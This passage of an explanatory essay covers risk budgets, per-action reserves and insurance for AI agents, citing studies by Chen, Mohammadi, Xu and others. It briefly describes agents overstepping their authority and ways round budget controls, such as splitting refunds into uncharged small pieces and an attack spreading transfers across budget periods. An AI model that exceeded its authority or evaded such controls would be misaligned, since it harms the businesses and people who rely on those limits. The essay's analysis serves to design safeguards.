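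Mohammadi argues that simply adding up scores suits a few closely supervised agents but not a large group whose losses may be correlated. The criticism is fair, but Mohammadi's program also adds up charges, and it failed in 59% of runs when recoveries fell together. Both budgets need to account for single events that can make many actions worse.

### Putting a price on each action

Another approach is to set money aside before an agent acts. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a system that charges each action against a reserve. The charge is a cautious estimate of how much more the action could lose than a safe alternative. If the remaining reserve covers the charge, the agent can go ahead. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the type of action.

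| Type of action | What happens if the reserve is too small |
|---|---|
| Read data, add data or make a small payment | The agent goes ahead, because these carry no charge |
| Change existing data | The system records the proposed change without making it |
| Destroy data | The system logs the proposal |
| Make a large payment | The system drafts the payment for a person to approve |
| Make a commitment to an outsider | The system asks a person |

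Chen ranks commitments to outsiders as the hardest to insure, because undoing them without the other side's agreement "cannot be priced at any budget". A company that agrees with Chen may not want to approve such a commitment just because a program has produced a price that fits the reserve.

The free category has the opposite problem. If an agent splits a refund into pieces, Chen's system counts them as one refund, but a thousand separate small refunds would use none of the reserve. A company would need a loss budget for those too.

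Chen does offer a way to set charges that cover the total loss even if individual losses are correlated. If the chances of each action losing more than its charge add up to 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the charges cover the total. Applied to Mohammadi's orders, this rule would raise the charge from 52% of the price to about 73%, and the budget would fit 22 orders instead of 32. But the charges would still have to reflect current conditions, so a sudden fall in recoveries that nobody had allowed for would defeat this rule too.

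In Chen's tests, the reserve needed to allow half of the agents' consequential actions varied 22-fold across four settings, including customer refunds and airline bookings, so a company can't copy its budget from one kind of work to another.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calculates insurance premiums from the customer, the task and a record of what the agent did. It distinguishes a premium, which pays for a loss, from a review, which may prevent it. Its rule for reviews is much the same as the one in the hotel example, but counts the saving in insurance claims.

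They tested this on 1,000 recordings of coding agents. Intervening in 18.8% of tasks reduced the average of the worst 5% of estimated losses by 72%. Accurate premiums on their own left those losses unchanged. The figures come from rules based on public incidents, not from real insurance claims, so they are better evidence for where to direct reviews than for how much money reviews would save.

### Whether insurance makes a loss affordable

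Insurance can make a loss affordable without making the commitment more reversible. The sole trader with $8,000 can't cover a mistaken $10,000 hotel booking unless she has insurance that pays all but the first $1,000. The hotel still keeps the money, but the insurer bears most of the loss. She also has to stay in business until the insurer pays.

But first she needs a policy that covers the mistake. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Stewarts, finds it unclear whether traditional insurance will pay when an agent causes harm and nobody can identify a human error. Some insurers are also removing cover. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes standard clauses for general liability policies that exclude injury and property damage arising from generative AI.

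Other insurers are starting to offer this kind of coverage. Cowbell plans to sell a policy to small and medium-sized US businesses from 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy will address misdirected transactions and AI agents that exceed their authority or act without required approval. A business with this policy still has to decide what its agents may do and when they need approval.

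Insurers offer modest amounts of cover. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That would be plenty for the company with fifty purchasing agents, but it is about a ninth of Knight's loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It relies on insurers' public statements, so its results do not show which claims insurers would pay.

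An insurer has a similar problem to the purchasing company's, because it can limit what it pays each customer and still face claims from all of them at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could affect a large share of an insurer's customers. Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the only new obstacle to insuring AI.

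Taking on more customers does not remove this risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a shared failure that costs $10,000 per customer, and the average loss in other years is $100. The expected annual loss is $199 per customer. An insurer that charged 10,000 customers exactly that would collect about $2 million a year, but a shared failure would cost it $100 million.

Xu and colleagues give the general formula. Let q be the chance of a shared failure, M the average loss per customer if it happens and m the average loss if it doesn't. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

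q(1 − q)(M − m)²,

which is zero only if a shared failure is impossible, certain or no worse than usual. In this example, the standard deviation stays at about $985 per customer, five times the expected loss.

An insurer can charge extra to prepare for such a year. In one simulation by Xu and colleagues, this raised the share of cases in which premiums covered claims and running costs from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the models. This makes sense for insurers but leaves customers without cover for the failures most likely to hit many of them at once. For the most extreme losses, Trout and colleagues suggest a fund shared by AI developers, bonds whose investors lose money after a catastrophe, and government support. Trout works for a company that insures AI,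 yet their report does not claim that ordinary insurance can cover everything.

### Who sets the budget, and in what unit

As with a founder's loss limit, a person has to set the budget, even if a program enforces it. Mohammadi leaves that decision to an authority outside the program and warns that a company can't simply use its tolerance for loss as its budget for charges. Whoever sets the budget must understand how the charges relate to real losses and have the right to risk that much of the owners' money.

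The length of the budget period matters as much as the amount. If the agents used the full budget on each of 250 trading days, the average exposure would total $30 million over the year. In one of Mohammadi's tests, an attack that spread its transfers over three budget periods got 72% of them through, because the budget refilled each time. A company therefore needs a longer-term limit as well as a daily one, and an owner with several groups of agents needs a limit across all of them.

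Some losses have no sensible price in dollars. Mohammadi suggests keeping separate balances for money, lost data, interrupted service and legal exposure, with a charge for each, but did not test this. For example, instead of pricing patient records, a hospital could limit how many an agent may send outside the organisation in a day. An appointment time and an HIV diagnosis would then count equally unless someone gave them different weights.

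Insurance might pay the hospital's legal costs and compensate a patient whose diagnosis became public, but the diagnosis would not become private again. A budget for such disclosures, or for deaths in a military operation, also differs from one for purchases because other people bear the harm. Setting any budget above zero means deciding in advance how much of that harm to accept on their behalf. The finance director's authority to risk the hospital's money does not give her the right to decide how many patients may lose their privacy.
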